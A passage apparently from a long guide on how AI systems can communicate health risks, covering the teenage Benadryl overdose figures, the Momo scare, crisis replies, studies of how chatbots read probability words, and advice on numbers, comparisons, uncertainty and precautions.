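|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's Poison Centers, 2024 and 2025 | Teenage cases involving diphenhydramine | 10,068 | 13,284 | Up 32% |
| America's Poison Centers, January to May, 2025 and 2026 | Teenage cases with diphenhydramine only | Under 3,090 | 6,179 | More than double |
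| Washington State, monthly average, 2025 and early 2026 | Teenage cases with diphenhydramine | 32 | 52 | Up 63% |
| Georgia, year to date, 2025 and 2026 | Teenage cases with diphenhydramine products | 170 | 278 | Up 64% |

The annual totals appear to include teenagers who also took another substance, while the five-month count excludes them. Fox News' *Poison centers link growing Benadryl abuse among teens* (2026) describes both as counts of cases involving diphenhydramine alone. MDLinx (2026), a site for doctors, makes a larger error, saying that calls in half of 2026 were more than double those in all of 2025.

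Multiplying the five-month count by 12/5 would probably also overestimate the year's total, because the count covers only January to May, and Farah and colleagues found that calls about suspected suicide attempts fall in June, July and December.

The state figures, from Washington (Washington Poison Center, *Significant increase in youth diphenhydramine overdoses*, 2026) and Georgia (WSB-TV, 2026), suggest a large rise but not a doubling. Other states may have had steeper rises, or cases with diphenhydramine alone may have grown faster than mixed ones. Teenage poisoning cases of all kinds rose by only 5.1% from 2024 to 2025, so more calls overall cannot explain the increase in diphenhydramine cases that year.

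### Most cases are probably self-harm

Drug abuse could account for at most about a quarter of the increase, based on the association's own figures. According to the advisory, though, the increase seems to come from teenagers who take the drug to get high, not from accidental mistakes with medicines. If cases more than doubled to 6,179, there were at least 3,090 more than a year earlier. Only about 816 cases in 2026 were abuse, so abuse added at most that many, even if there was none in early 2025.

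The advisory does not mention self-harm, and there seems to be no public national figure for its share of the 2026 cases. In *This Hasn’t Been a Drill*, the poison centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia attributes over 80% of its teenage diphenhydramine poisonings to attempts at self-harm. In KSL's *Benadryl overdoses have reached a new high in Utah* (2026), Michael Moss, medical director of Utah's poison centre, attributes most of the overdoses to suicide attempts and about 15% to abuse or misuse. He adds that the suicide attempts are the most severe.

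The split between self-harm and challenge cases is uncertain because staff have to judge intent, often from what a frightened or delirious teenager tells them. Poison centres also count self-harm without intent to die as "suspected suicide". But even if many cases were misclassified, self-harm would still account for far more of them than the challenge.

A parent who asks about TikTok may need to hear about low mood instead. A child who has been very low for months but has never seen a Benadryl video may be at more risk than one who has watched several and thinks they are stupid.

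### Labelled use and overdose

The FDA calls diphenhydramine "a safe and effective medicine" when people use it as recommended. In overdose it can cause delirium, overheating, seizures, abnormal heart rhythms and cardiac arrest. The Washington Poison Center warns that symptoms typically begin within 30 minutes of swallowing tablets and may last for days.

Moss says that the vast majority of patients who get to a hospital "will do just fine". An assistant can still call the challenge very dangerous, because some patients who reach a hospital die and others may not get there in time. Nobody counts attempts, so an assistant cannot give the risk of death per attempt and should not invent a figure.

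Worried parents may also ask about ordinary doses. If a child took the labelled dose of diphenhydramine for hives last night and is well this morning, the parent has no reason to call an ambulance. Another antihistamine may still be a better choice. The children's emergency department at Yale has switched to cetirizine, which is newer and causes less drowsiness. Gary Soffer, a paediatrician there, told Connecticut Public that even regular, appropriate doses of diphenhydramine have long-term implications. An assistant can suggest asking a pharmacist about alternatives without implying that last night's dose poisoned the child.

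The assistant should also check the active ingredient. Yockey notes that products called Benadryl contain different drugs in some other countries. In the United States, diphenhydramine is also in sleep aids such as ZzzQuil and in some night-time painkillers that contain paracetamol, which is dangerous in overdose for other reasons. A parent who locks up only the Benadryl may leave other diphenhydramine products within reach.

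### Momo, a challenge that hardly existed

In 2018 and 2019, parents in several countries heard that a character called Momo was sending children messages telling them to hurt themselves. The picture used for Momo showed a sculpture by a Japanese artist, Keisuke Aiso, who had nothing to do with any challenge. In the summer of 2018, news reports connected Momo with the death of a 12-year-old girl in Argentina, but nobody established that a challenge had caused it.

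The British panic began in February 2019, after a mother posted a warning in a local Facebook group. Police and schools passed on similar warnings, and newspapers reported them. Jim Waterson wrote in *The Guardian* that month that charities had found no evidence that the challenge itself had harmed anyone. The NSPCC, a children's charity, had received more calls about it from journalists than from parents. YouTube said it had seen no recent evidence of videos promoting the challenge.

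Many children learned about Momo from adults who were trying to protect them, and some were badly frightened by the picture. An assistant in February 2019 could have told a parent: "I can't find a confirmed case of a child being hurt by this. Most of what's spreading is the warning. You don't need to show your daughter the picture, but you could ask if anything online has scared her lately."

The Momo warnings could be traced only to other warnings, much as the descriptions of bixonimania could be traced to one team. In the Benadryl scare, hospitals and poison centres are treating real patients, regardless of what is happening on TikTok. An assistant should look for harm that someone has recorded independently of the posts. But in the first days of a new challenge, it may find none because nobody has had time to record any. It is then safer to say "I can't find any confirmed injuries yet"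 than "It's a hoax".

### How many teenagers take part

Praesidio Safeguarding, a British child-protection consultancy, published the best-known survey of online challenges in 2021, with funding from TikTok. The researchers questioned more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. About one teenager in five had taken part in an online challenge, usually a harmless one such as a dance. Around 2% had tried one they considered risky and dangerous, and 0.3% had tried one they considered "really dangerous".

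The survey was not about Benadryl, and TikTok had an obvious interest in low numbers. The teenagers judged the danger themselves, and someone who thinks an overdose is fun might not have called it dangerous. The 0.3% represents a few dozen people at most, so the true share could easily be double or half that.

Even so, it supports saying "unlikely" when the assistant knows nothing else about the child. It doesn't show that the problem is small, because if 0.3% of American teenagers had tried something really dangerous, that would be about 90,000 people. The assistant should also adjust its estimate for a particular child based on what the parent reports. MA & RI Poison Center's *A Fact Sheet for School-Based Health Professionals* (2025) recommends open-ended, non-judgmental conversations, which are also the easiest way for a parent to find out whether their child has tried something dangerous.

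### Do warnings prompt imitation?

A warning can make people curious. In September 2022 the FDA warned against cooking chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine. TikTok told BuzzFeed News that users searched the app for "NyQuil chicken" five times on the day before the warning and about 7,000 times on a single day a week later. But TikTok had a reason to blame others, and its figures count searches, not attempts. Most of the people searching were probably curious about why anyone would do something so foolish.

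Research on anti-drug advertising is more worrying. In *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (2008), Robert Hornik and colleagues evaluated a large American campaign against marijuana. Young people who saw more of the adverts were no less likely to use marijuana later, and on some measures they became more inclined to. The constant warnings may have made marijuana seem common among people their age. If so, an assistant that falsely tells a teenager "this is sweeping the country" could make them more inclined to try it.

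The strongest evidence of imitation concerns suicide. In a *BMJ* meta-analysis of studies of news coverage, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. These are observational studies of mass coverage of famous people, so they may have little bearing on a private reply to one user. But they are a good reason to leave out methods, especially since so many diphenhydramine overdoses are suicide attempts.

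Asking someone directly about suicide seems safe. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned more than 2,000 American high-school students to a survey with or without questions about suicidal thoughts. Students who got the questions were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than those who didn't. The study tested a classroom questionnaire, not a chatbot, but there is little reason to expect that a gentle question from an assistant would give someone the idea.

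### Someone who has already taken it

If the user or someone with them may have taken an overdose, the assistant should say what to do in its first sentence. Whether the challenge is a real trend no longer matters. The reply could be: "Call Poison Help now at 1-800-222-1222, even if you feel fine. It's free, confidential and open all night. If anyone collapses, has a seizure, has trouble breathing or can't be woken, call 911 instead. Don't stay on your own, and keep the packet so you can tell them what it was. Were you trying to hurt yourself? If so, please tell them that too. You can also call or text 988 at any time."

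The emergency signs come from MedlinePlus, a US government health site, as cited in *3 Connecticut children die from apparent diphenhydramine overdoses* (Najib, 2026). The 988 number is the American suicide and crisis line. All three numbers work only in certain countries, so the assistant should give local ones if the user seems to be elsewhere, or say "your local emergency number" if it can't tell where the user is.

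When a user gives an amount and asks whether it is safe, the assistant should not try to work it out. Comparing a dose with a limit is suitable for a protein powder but dangerous here, because the user may be confused, may have miscounted or may have taken something else as well. False reassurance could do the most damage at this point. Moss advises people to call the poison centre even if they aren't sure they have taken too much. The staff can ask questions and call back, and many callers will learn that they can stay at home.

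The assistant should keep the reply short. A long explanation of how the drug affects the heart can wait until someone is on the phone.

### A parent and a curious teenager

For the parent of the 14-year-old, the assistant has time to answer all three questions: "Some teenagers do take dangerous amounts of Benadryl, but nobody knows how many are copying a challenge. US poison centres recorded about 2 cases per 10,000 teenagers in the first five months of 2026, and most were probably self-harm rather than a dare. Your child is unlikely to try it, but an overdose can cause seizures or stop the heart, so I'd lock up anything with diphenhydramine in it, along with your other medicines. I'd also ask what they've seen online and, if they've seemed very low, whether they've thought about hurting themselves. If you ever suspect an overdose, the number to call is Poison Help on 1-800-222-1222, or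 911 if they collapse or can't be woken."

Locking up medicines is worth the small trouble even when the danger is unlikely, and it protects against self-harm as well as dares. CHOP also suggests buying the smallest pack that meets the family's needs. For a parent already worried about a particular child, the Minnesota Department of Health lists warning signs, including missing medicine bottles and sudden drowsiness, confusion or agitation. Sudden confusion with a missing bottle is a reason to get help at once.

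A teenager who asks "what does the Benadryl challenge feel like?" may be curious, planning to try it, or thinking about suicide. The assistant usually can't tell which from one message. It could answer: "It's mostly horrible. Doctors who treat these overdoses describe patients who have frightening hallucinations and don't know who or where they are. It can also cause seizures or stop your heart. I won't go into amounts. If a friend has taken a lot, call Poison Help at 1-800-222-1222, or 911 if they pass out or have a seizure. Is this just curiosity, or have things been rough lately?"

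The answer tells the teenager something the videos may leave out. Moss contrasts these hallucinations with the pleasant ones people associate with LSD, and someone who wants to get high may care more about that than about a rare death. The question at the end gives a teenager in trouble a chance to say so. If the teenager says it is only curiosity, the assistant should accept that and stop asking.

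### Refusing or answering

Some developers would rather have the assistant refuse the teenager's question altogether. The assistant cannot check anyone's age or intentions, and a description of an overdose might interest someone at risk. A user who is only curious also seems to lose very little from a refusal.

Refusing could seriously harm other users, though. A teenager whose friend is already confused may phrase the question the same way, and "I can't help with that" delays the call for help. A teenager who is thinking of trying the challenge will go back to the app where they heard about it. A parent who asks what an overdose looks like needs the answer to recognise one.

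The assistant can avoid most of the danger by withholding only what would help someone take an overdose: amounts, ways to strengthen or prolong the effects, ways to hide it from adults, and the search terms people use to get around TikTok's blocks. Withholding amounts matters even though a determined teenager can find them on some news and medical sites, because an assistant could adjust an amount to the user's weight and answer follow-up questions, which a news story can't do. Saying the request is "for a school project" should not change the answer, since a project on the challenge doesn't need a dose.

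Exaggerating the danger is a poor alternative to refusing to answer. If the assistant says that one extra tablet could kill, a teenager who has taken two by mistake and been fine will know that this is wrong, and may not believe the assistant's warning about seizures. A plain answer also carries some risk, because a few users may find even an unpleasant description attractive. No study seems to have compared refusals with plain answers for questions like these, so the case for answering rests on judgement. When the user shows signs of wanting to die, the assistant should stop discussing the drug's effects and focus on keeping them safe by asking who is with them, whether they can move away from the medicine, and whether they will call 988 now.

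## Choosing words, numbers and comparisons

An assistant can work out a risk correctly and still mislead the user with the word it uses to describe that risk. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect is one that affects at most 1 in 1,000 people who take the drug. When researchers ask the public what "rare" means, the average answer is about 1 in 10.

### Words for probabilities

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how chatbots interpret such words. In March 2025, the researchers wrote questions a patient might ask and put them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2.0, Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o. The table compares the chatbots' readings of four words with the European Commission's definitions for drug labels and with the public's average readings in earlier studies.

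| Word | EU drug labels | Public, average | Four chatbots, average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% and 80.0% |

The chatbots' average for "rare" is 4.2%, about 40 times the EU ceiling of 0.1%. If 10,000 people took a drug with a "rare" side effect, at most 10 would get it under the EU definition, compared with 420 at the chatbots' average. An assistant asked to explain an accurate leaflet could therefore alarm the user needlessly. The assistant should look up the definition its source uses, because definitions vary. In the United States, for example, a "rare disease" is one with fewer than 200,000 patients, or less than 1 person in 1,650, according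 to Vanderbilt Health.

The chatbots gave these figures because the researchers' instructions required a number. Without that instruction, ChatGPT and Gemini left out the number about 93% of the time, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. They left it out more often when the question was anxiously worded (odds ratio 4.63) or the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25). Because leaving it out was so common, these ratios make the difference look larger than it was. If half of the questions were anxiously worded, as the results suggest, Claude left out the number for about 19% of calm questions and 43% of anxious ones. Anxious wording also made the replies 69% longer.

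Leaving out the number may not calm people. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* describes an experiment on information about breast cancer treatment. Women who read about hormone treatment without any probabilities rated its risk 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 among women who saw the probabilities in a picture. The ratings for chemotherapy did not clearly differ.

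All four chatbots are now long out of date. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 11 probability words on 19 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but generally gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%. People's answers for "possible" cluster near 0 and near 50%. The study tested the words alone, without a drug or disease, and didn't include "rare", so the results don't show whether newer models read drug labels correctly.

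An assistant that uses words such as "rare" and "common" as the public does may still be misunderstood, because people disagree about what they mean. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, most people preferred numbers, with or without words.

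In trials of medicine leaflets, people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was given in words instead of numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 120 patients who took statins, a type of cholesterol drug. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number said 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten trials and found the same effect. People who get only a word have to supply the number themselves, like the BBC readers who had to guess the missing absolute risks.

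The evidence is less clear on whether an assistant should add a word such as "rare" to the number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without a word, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. But in a trial that Yang and colleagues describe, adding a word to the number raised people's estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, although only four of the increases were statistically significant. The assistant can usually leave the word out. If the user has already read it, the assistant should translate it into a number: "The leaflet calls this 'rare', which here means at most 1 person in 1,000."

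Developers may need to ask for numbers explicitly. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT research papers on six medical procedures and asked it to explain the risks simply to an average patient. ChatGPT left out every percentage. One paper reported weakness in 95% of chemotherapy patients, which ChatGPT changed to "may feel very tired or weak". When the researchers also supplied a patient leaflet, named both documents and told ChatGPT it could use details from the paper, it included 94% of the details they were looking for. They got consistent results with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

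A word is still better than a number when no figure exists. Nobody has calculated the probability that paracetamol causes autism, so "very unlikely", followed by the reason, is more honest than an invented "3%".

### Matching words to likelihood and certainty

Jackson and colleagues gave chatbots a word and asked for a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) did the reverse with nine models. They simulated forecasts, such as the chance of a flood or of a patient having cancer, and presented each as a list of 100 estimates. The estimates centre on the likelihood of the event and cluster more tightly when the forecast is more certain.

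For each list, the model chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty.

The researchers calculated both scores in the same way. They compared every pair of forecasts for which the model had chosen different phrases. A pair earned 1 point if the forecast with the stronger phrase really had the higher value, half a point if the values were equal, and nothing if they were the wrong way round. The score also fell if the model used fewer than seven phrases:

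- score = (points ÷ number of pairs) × (log of phrases used ÷ log of 7)

This formula measures only whether the phrases are in the right order, so a model could call a 35% chance "about as likely as not" and a 65% chance "virtually certain" and still score a perfect 1. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's choices with the ranges experts assign to these phrases, and found they were off by an average of only 8 percentage points.

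GPT-5.4's score of 0.37 does not mean that it was right 37% of the time. A model that chose among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5, and one that used only three phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.56. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, all the models relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", however certain the forecast was. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead of the setting that generated them.

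The moderate phrases may also have been partly right. Even in the least certain forecasts, nearly all the estimates for an event with a likelihood near 50% were within about 14 percentage points of the centre. "Completely uncertain" would be an odd description of that range, but a model had to use the phrase somewhere to get full marks. GPT-5.4 probably did vary its wording too little, though the problem seems less serious than 0.37 suggests.

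Making the models choose from set phrases also leaves out most of the ways an assistant can express uncertainty. The models could not give a range or explain why an estimate was unreliable. In a health scare, people often doubt whether the exposure causes the harm at all, and a list of 100 estimates contains no information about confounding. A model that does badly on this test might still write "this comes from one small study" when it can choose its own words.

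### Frequencies, percentages and pictures

Writers on risk often recommend frequencies ("7 in 100") over percentages ("7%"), but the evidence is mixed. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, describes frequencies as consistently easier to understand. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises an older review of 35 studies that also favoured them. But Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found conflicting results on which format people remember or calculate with better. Their companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reports strong evidence that a risk seems equally large in either format.

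The reviews may disagree partly because they cover different tasks. Frequencies help doctors a great deal to work out what a positive test result means, a task that involves several probabilities. Ancker and colleagues analyse that task separately. A user asking about bacon only has to read one or two numbers.

Using frequencies also encourages writers to say who is at risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify the group. The guide prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", but considers a percentage just as clear with the same details.

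An assistant should avoid giving risks as "1 in 20", "1 in 300" and so on, where the second number changes each time. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a risk as larger in this format than as a percentage or a number per 100. The format also makes risks harder to compare, because 1 in 25 is a bigger risk than 1 in 200 even though 25 is the smaller number. The same risks are easier to compare as "40 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000", and people calculate more accurately when the denominators match.

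The assistant should keep one denominator throughout a reply. It can usually choose the smallest of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 that makes every figure a whole number. If it wrote "3 in 100" in one sentence and "20 in 1,000" in the next, a hurried reader might compare 3 with 20 and think the second risk is larger. It should also avoid decimals, because each added decimal place makes a percentage harder to remember.

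Telling people how many are unharmed can change what they experience. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Among those who read the usual negative description of side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version. An assistant therefore has good reason to add "and 93 don't" to "7 in 100 get bowel cancer", though giving only the 93 would hide the risk.

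An icon array is a grid of symbols, usually 100, in which the coloured ones represent the people affected. For processed meat, an assistant that can draw could show 100 figures, with 6 in one colour for the people who would get bowel cancer anyway, 1 in another for the extra case, and 93 in grey. The grey figures are essential. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that, compared with the number alone, a picture of only the affected people makes a risk seem larger, and the full grid makes it seem smaller. But these studies mostly measured how large the risk seemed, and people don't necessarily judge a risk more accurately when it seems smaller.

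The assistant can accompany "4 in 100" with a grid representing all 100 people, since adding the grid doesn't change how large the risk seems. People remember a grid better if it uses human figures instead of blocks. A risk of 4 in 10,000 would need a grid of 10,000 figures, so a plain sentence is better.

### Comparisons with everyday risks

Many people can't judge how large a risk of 4 in 10,000 is, so writers often compare it with a familiar risk, such as driving. This seems to help less than they hope. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chances of other events doesn't change how large a risk seems. *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* (Richter, Giroldi and colleagues, 2025) describes Dutch focus groups that included only six patients. Family doctors liked comparing the chance of a treatment outcome with that of a car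 accident, but patients who had difficulty with health information found the comparison confusing.

Comparisons can also sound belittling. Suppose a parent has learned that a fruit purée contained lead, and the assistant says the risk is smaller than that of driving to the shop. The parent chose to drive and benefited from the trip but never agreed to the lead, and Slovic thought it reasonable for people to care about that difference. The comparison covers only the size of the danger and implies that anyone who drives has no right to complain about the purée. It also doesn't help with the decision, since the parent can avoid the purée and still drive.

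There is little direct evidence about which comparisons offend people. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that ranked 14 sample comparisons by how acceptable the public would find them. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1990) had four groups of people rate the same comparisons, and found no correlation between their ratings and the manual's predictions. It still seems sensible to avoid comparing a risk someone chose with one they didn't, but this advice rests more on tact than on an established finding.

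A comparison is more useful when both things involve the same harm or substance. The assistant can compare the lead in a protein powder with the lead an adult gets from all other sources, or one fever medicine with another that the user could take instead. If the user asks how a danger compares with driving, the assistant should answer, since the user has chosen the comparison.

Both risks must also cover the same period. Suppose a contaminant kills 1 in 1,000 people over a lifetime and driving kills 1 in 10,000 people a year (both figures are invented). Over 50 years, driving would kill about 5 in 1,000, five times as many as the contaminant, even though the contaminant's risk looks ten times as high when the periods are ignored.

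### Saying how certain the evidence is

Developers may worry that users will stop trusting an assistant that admits doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested how stating uncertainty affects trust. They had 1,122 people read short texts about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Some readers saw only that figure, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

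Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, though this didn't happen again in a second experiment.

In the second experiment the researchers also halved or doubled the width of the range. People perceived about the same amount of uncertainty whatever the width. Ranges may reduce trust only slightly partly because readers don't notice how wide they are. An assistant should therefore explain what a range means for the user, for example by adding "even the highest figure is under 1 in 1,000."

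A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that an unquantified statement lowered trust in the information more than a range did, and it advises against sentences like "there is some uncertainty around this figure". But giving a range can also reduce trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* tested plain-language summaries about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, while the effect in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. In studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, a range made the source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, but dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%.

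When the evidence for a number is weak, the assistant should want users to doubt the number without concluding that the assistant itself is unreliable. Claiming too much certainty can also reduce trust. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites research in which people were more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty.

These experiments mostly concern official or scientific information, and a chatbot's readers may react differently. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers and became more confident when the explanation was longer, whether or not the answer was right. A long list of caveats could therefore make an assistant seem more reliable than it is.

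A range accounts only for chance, so the assistant should also name any other weakness in the evidence, such as "the researchers didn't record what other supplements people took." The user can then see what kind of study would settle the question.

### One scare, three answers

Suppose posts claim that "velroot tea", an invented herbal drink, quadruples the risk of liver damage. The only study followed 20,000 daily drinkers and 20,000 other adults for five years. Forty of the drinkers and 10 of the others went to hospital with serious liver injury, a yearly rate of 4 in 10,000 for drinkers and 1 in 10,000 for the others. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 2 to 8. The researchers did not record whether participants took other supplements, and the study included too few people with liver disease to measure their risk, which doctors expect to be higher.

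A user who drinks the tea every day asks whether the claim is true. The middle column of the table, read from top to bottom, is the assistant's complete reply.

| Part | Reply | Why the assistant words it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Velroot tea might raise your risk of serious liver injury, but the risk looks small." | This answers the question at once. "Might" reflects the doubt about the cause, and a number follows immediately to show what "small" means. |
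| Size | "In the only study so far, about 4 in 10,000 daily drinkers went to hospital with liver injury each year, compared with 1 in 10,000 people who didn't drink it." | The user gets both risks, with one denominator and a period, and can see where "quadruples" came from. |
| Certainty | "The figure for drinkers could be anywhere from 2 to 8 in 10,000, and nobody knows yet whether the tea or something else, such as other supplements, caused the difference." | The assistant gives both ends of the range, then states the doubt about causation separately. |
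| Who is at higher risk | "It's probably higher if you have liver disease or take medicine that can harm the liver." | Nobody has measured this risk, so the assistant uses a word instead of inventing a number. |
| Action | "I'd switch to another tea, which is an easy precaution. See a doctor today if your skin or eyes turn yellow or your urine turns dark." | Giving up one kind of tea costs the user very little, so weak evidence is enough to suggest it. The symptoms tell the user when to stop waiting. |

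An alarming answer could use the same facts: "Yes, it's true. A study of 40,000 people found that daily drinkers were four times as likely to go to hospital with serious liver injury, and the real figure could be eight times. Forty of them ended up there. It may be even more dangerous if you have liver disease. Stop drinking it now, and get help if your skin turns yellow."

A dismissive answer could do the same: "There's no need to worry. Each year, 9,996 out of 10,000 daily drinkers had no serious liver injury. Only one study has found a link, and it didn't show that the tea was to blame. The researchers didn't even record what other supplements people took. If you have liver disease you could ask your doctor, but otherwise enjoy your tea."

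Apart from the opening verdicts, almost everything in both answers is accurate. The alarming answer leaves out the baseline of 1 in 10,000, the lower end of the range and the possibility that something else caused the injuries. The dismissive answer also leaves out the baseline, so the user can't see that tea drinkers had four times as many cases. It omits the warning signs too, and a user who reads "no need to worry" may wait too long to get help if their eyes turn yellow.

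## Giving advice to worried or unconvinced users

An assistant can suggest giving up velroot tea on the strength of one weak study, because another tea will do just as well. It should not suggest giving up an asthma inhaler on the same evidence. The advice depends on the probability of harm, but also on how bad the harm would be and what the user loses by avoiding the exposure. A precaution is worth taking when:

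- probability of harm that it removes × severity of the harm > cost of the precaution

The downsides of a precaution include the money and trouble it takes and any new danger it creates. Comparing these with its benefits requires the same unit for both, such as deaths per million people or minutes of life.

### The same risk with different advice

Suppose posts claim that a colouring in a brand of cough sweet causes a fatal allergic reaction in 1 in 1,000,000 users a year. (All the figures in this example and the next are invented.) If each death takes away 40 years of life, the average user loses 40 years ÷ 1,000,000, or about 21 minutes a year. The uncoloured sweets on the same shelf cost the same and take a few seconds to pick up. Even if the assistant thinks the claim has only a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the expected loss is about two minutes a year, so switching still makes sense.

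The assistant could say: "I'd buy the uncoloured ones, since they cost the same. The danger is tiny even if the claim is true, so there's no need to worry about the ones you've eaten."

Now suppose the same colouring is in an inhaler that prevents asthma attacks, and again kills 1 in 1,000,000 users a year. Asthma attacks kill 10 in 1,000,000 people who use the inhaler each year, and 30 in 1,000,000 similar people who stop. If a million users stopped, they would avoid one death a year from the colouring but suffer 20 more from asthma. The colouring would have to be 20 times as deadly as the posts claim for stopping to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

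Here the assistant should tell the user to keep using the inhaler, because stopping it is much more dangerous than the colouring, even if the claim is true. It can add that a pharmacist may know of an equivalent inhaler without the colouring. If there is one, switching to it has almost no downside, as with avoiding the sweets.

After a 1995 warning about blood clots from contraceptive pills, many women stopped taking them. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy also causes blood clots more often than those pills did. Telling pregnant women to avoid paracetamol carries a similar danger if they leave a high fever untreated.

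The burden of a precaution varies from person to person, so the assistant often has to guess at it. Giving up a favourite food is trivial for one user and miserable for another who already eats very little. Precautions that are easy one at a time also add up, and a user who acts on every warning in their feed may end up dreading the supermarket. A substitute may also be no safer than what it replaces. Some manufacturers replaced the plastics chemical bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar hormonal effects.

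### Whether precautionary advice alarms people

Advice to take a precaution can suggest danger. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave 246 people at the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Every version stated that existing limits protect the public. Some versions also mentioned a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some places.

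People who read about a precaution felt more threatened, although for one of the three precautions the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was small, with the text people read accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. Reading about this lowered people's trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but didn't clearly change how threatened they felt.

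These texts described what authorities were doing or what communities were demanding, but gave readers nothing to do themselves. Reading about such actions and demands may be more unsettling than reading a tip about using a headset. Later studies of personal tips have mostly found weaker effects. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,448 people in Germany and Greece basic information about phone radiation, and also gave about half of them six tips for reducing their exposure. The tips did not make people more worried or less trusting, but Germans who read them rated phones as more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions (3.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 among Germans who did not get the tips).

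*RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026) reports a larger test by the same team, with 2,169 people. Tips again left worry and trust about the same, but raised the perceived danger of taking no precautions from 3.90 to 4.26. A third group, which also read an explanation of how precaution differs from prevention, was more worried than people who read only the basic information (3.61 against 3.31). The researchers had expected the explanation to calm people.

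*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) discusses one possible explanation for the earlier results, which is that the message seems to contradict itself. A reader who is told that the limits are safe, and then how to reduce their exposure, may decide that the limits aren't safe. But in both newer studies, readers rated the text with tips as slightly more consistent than the text without them, so contradiction can't fully explain the earlier results.

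Boehmert and colleagues also checked whether precautionary advice makes people feel ill. They sat 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi router and told them it was transmitting. Those who had read official advice to reduce their exposure reported no more symptoms than the others.

Most people have used a mobile phone for years, so these results may not apply to a substance they have just heard of. But the results do suggest that an assistant can recommend a cheap precaution without causing much alarm. It should name something the user can do and give the real reason ("it costs the same"), without lecturing on the precautionary principle.

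### Informing or persuading

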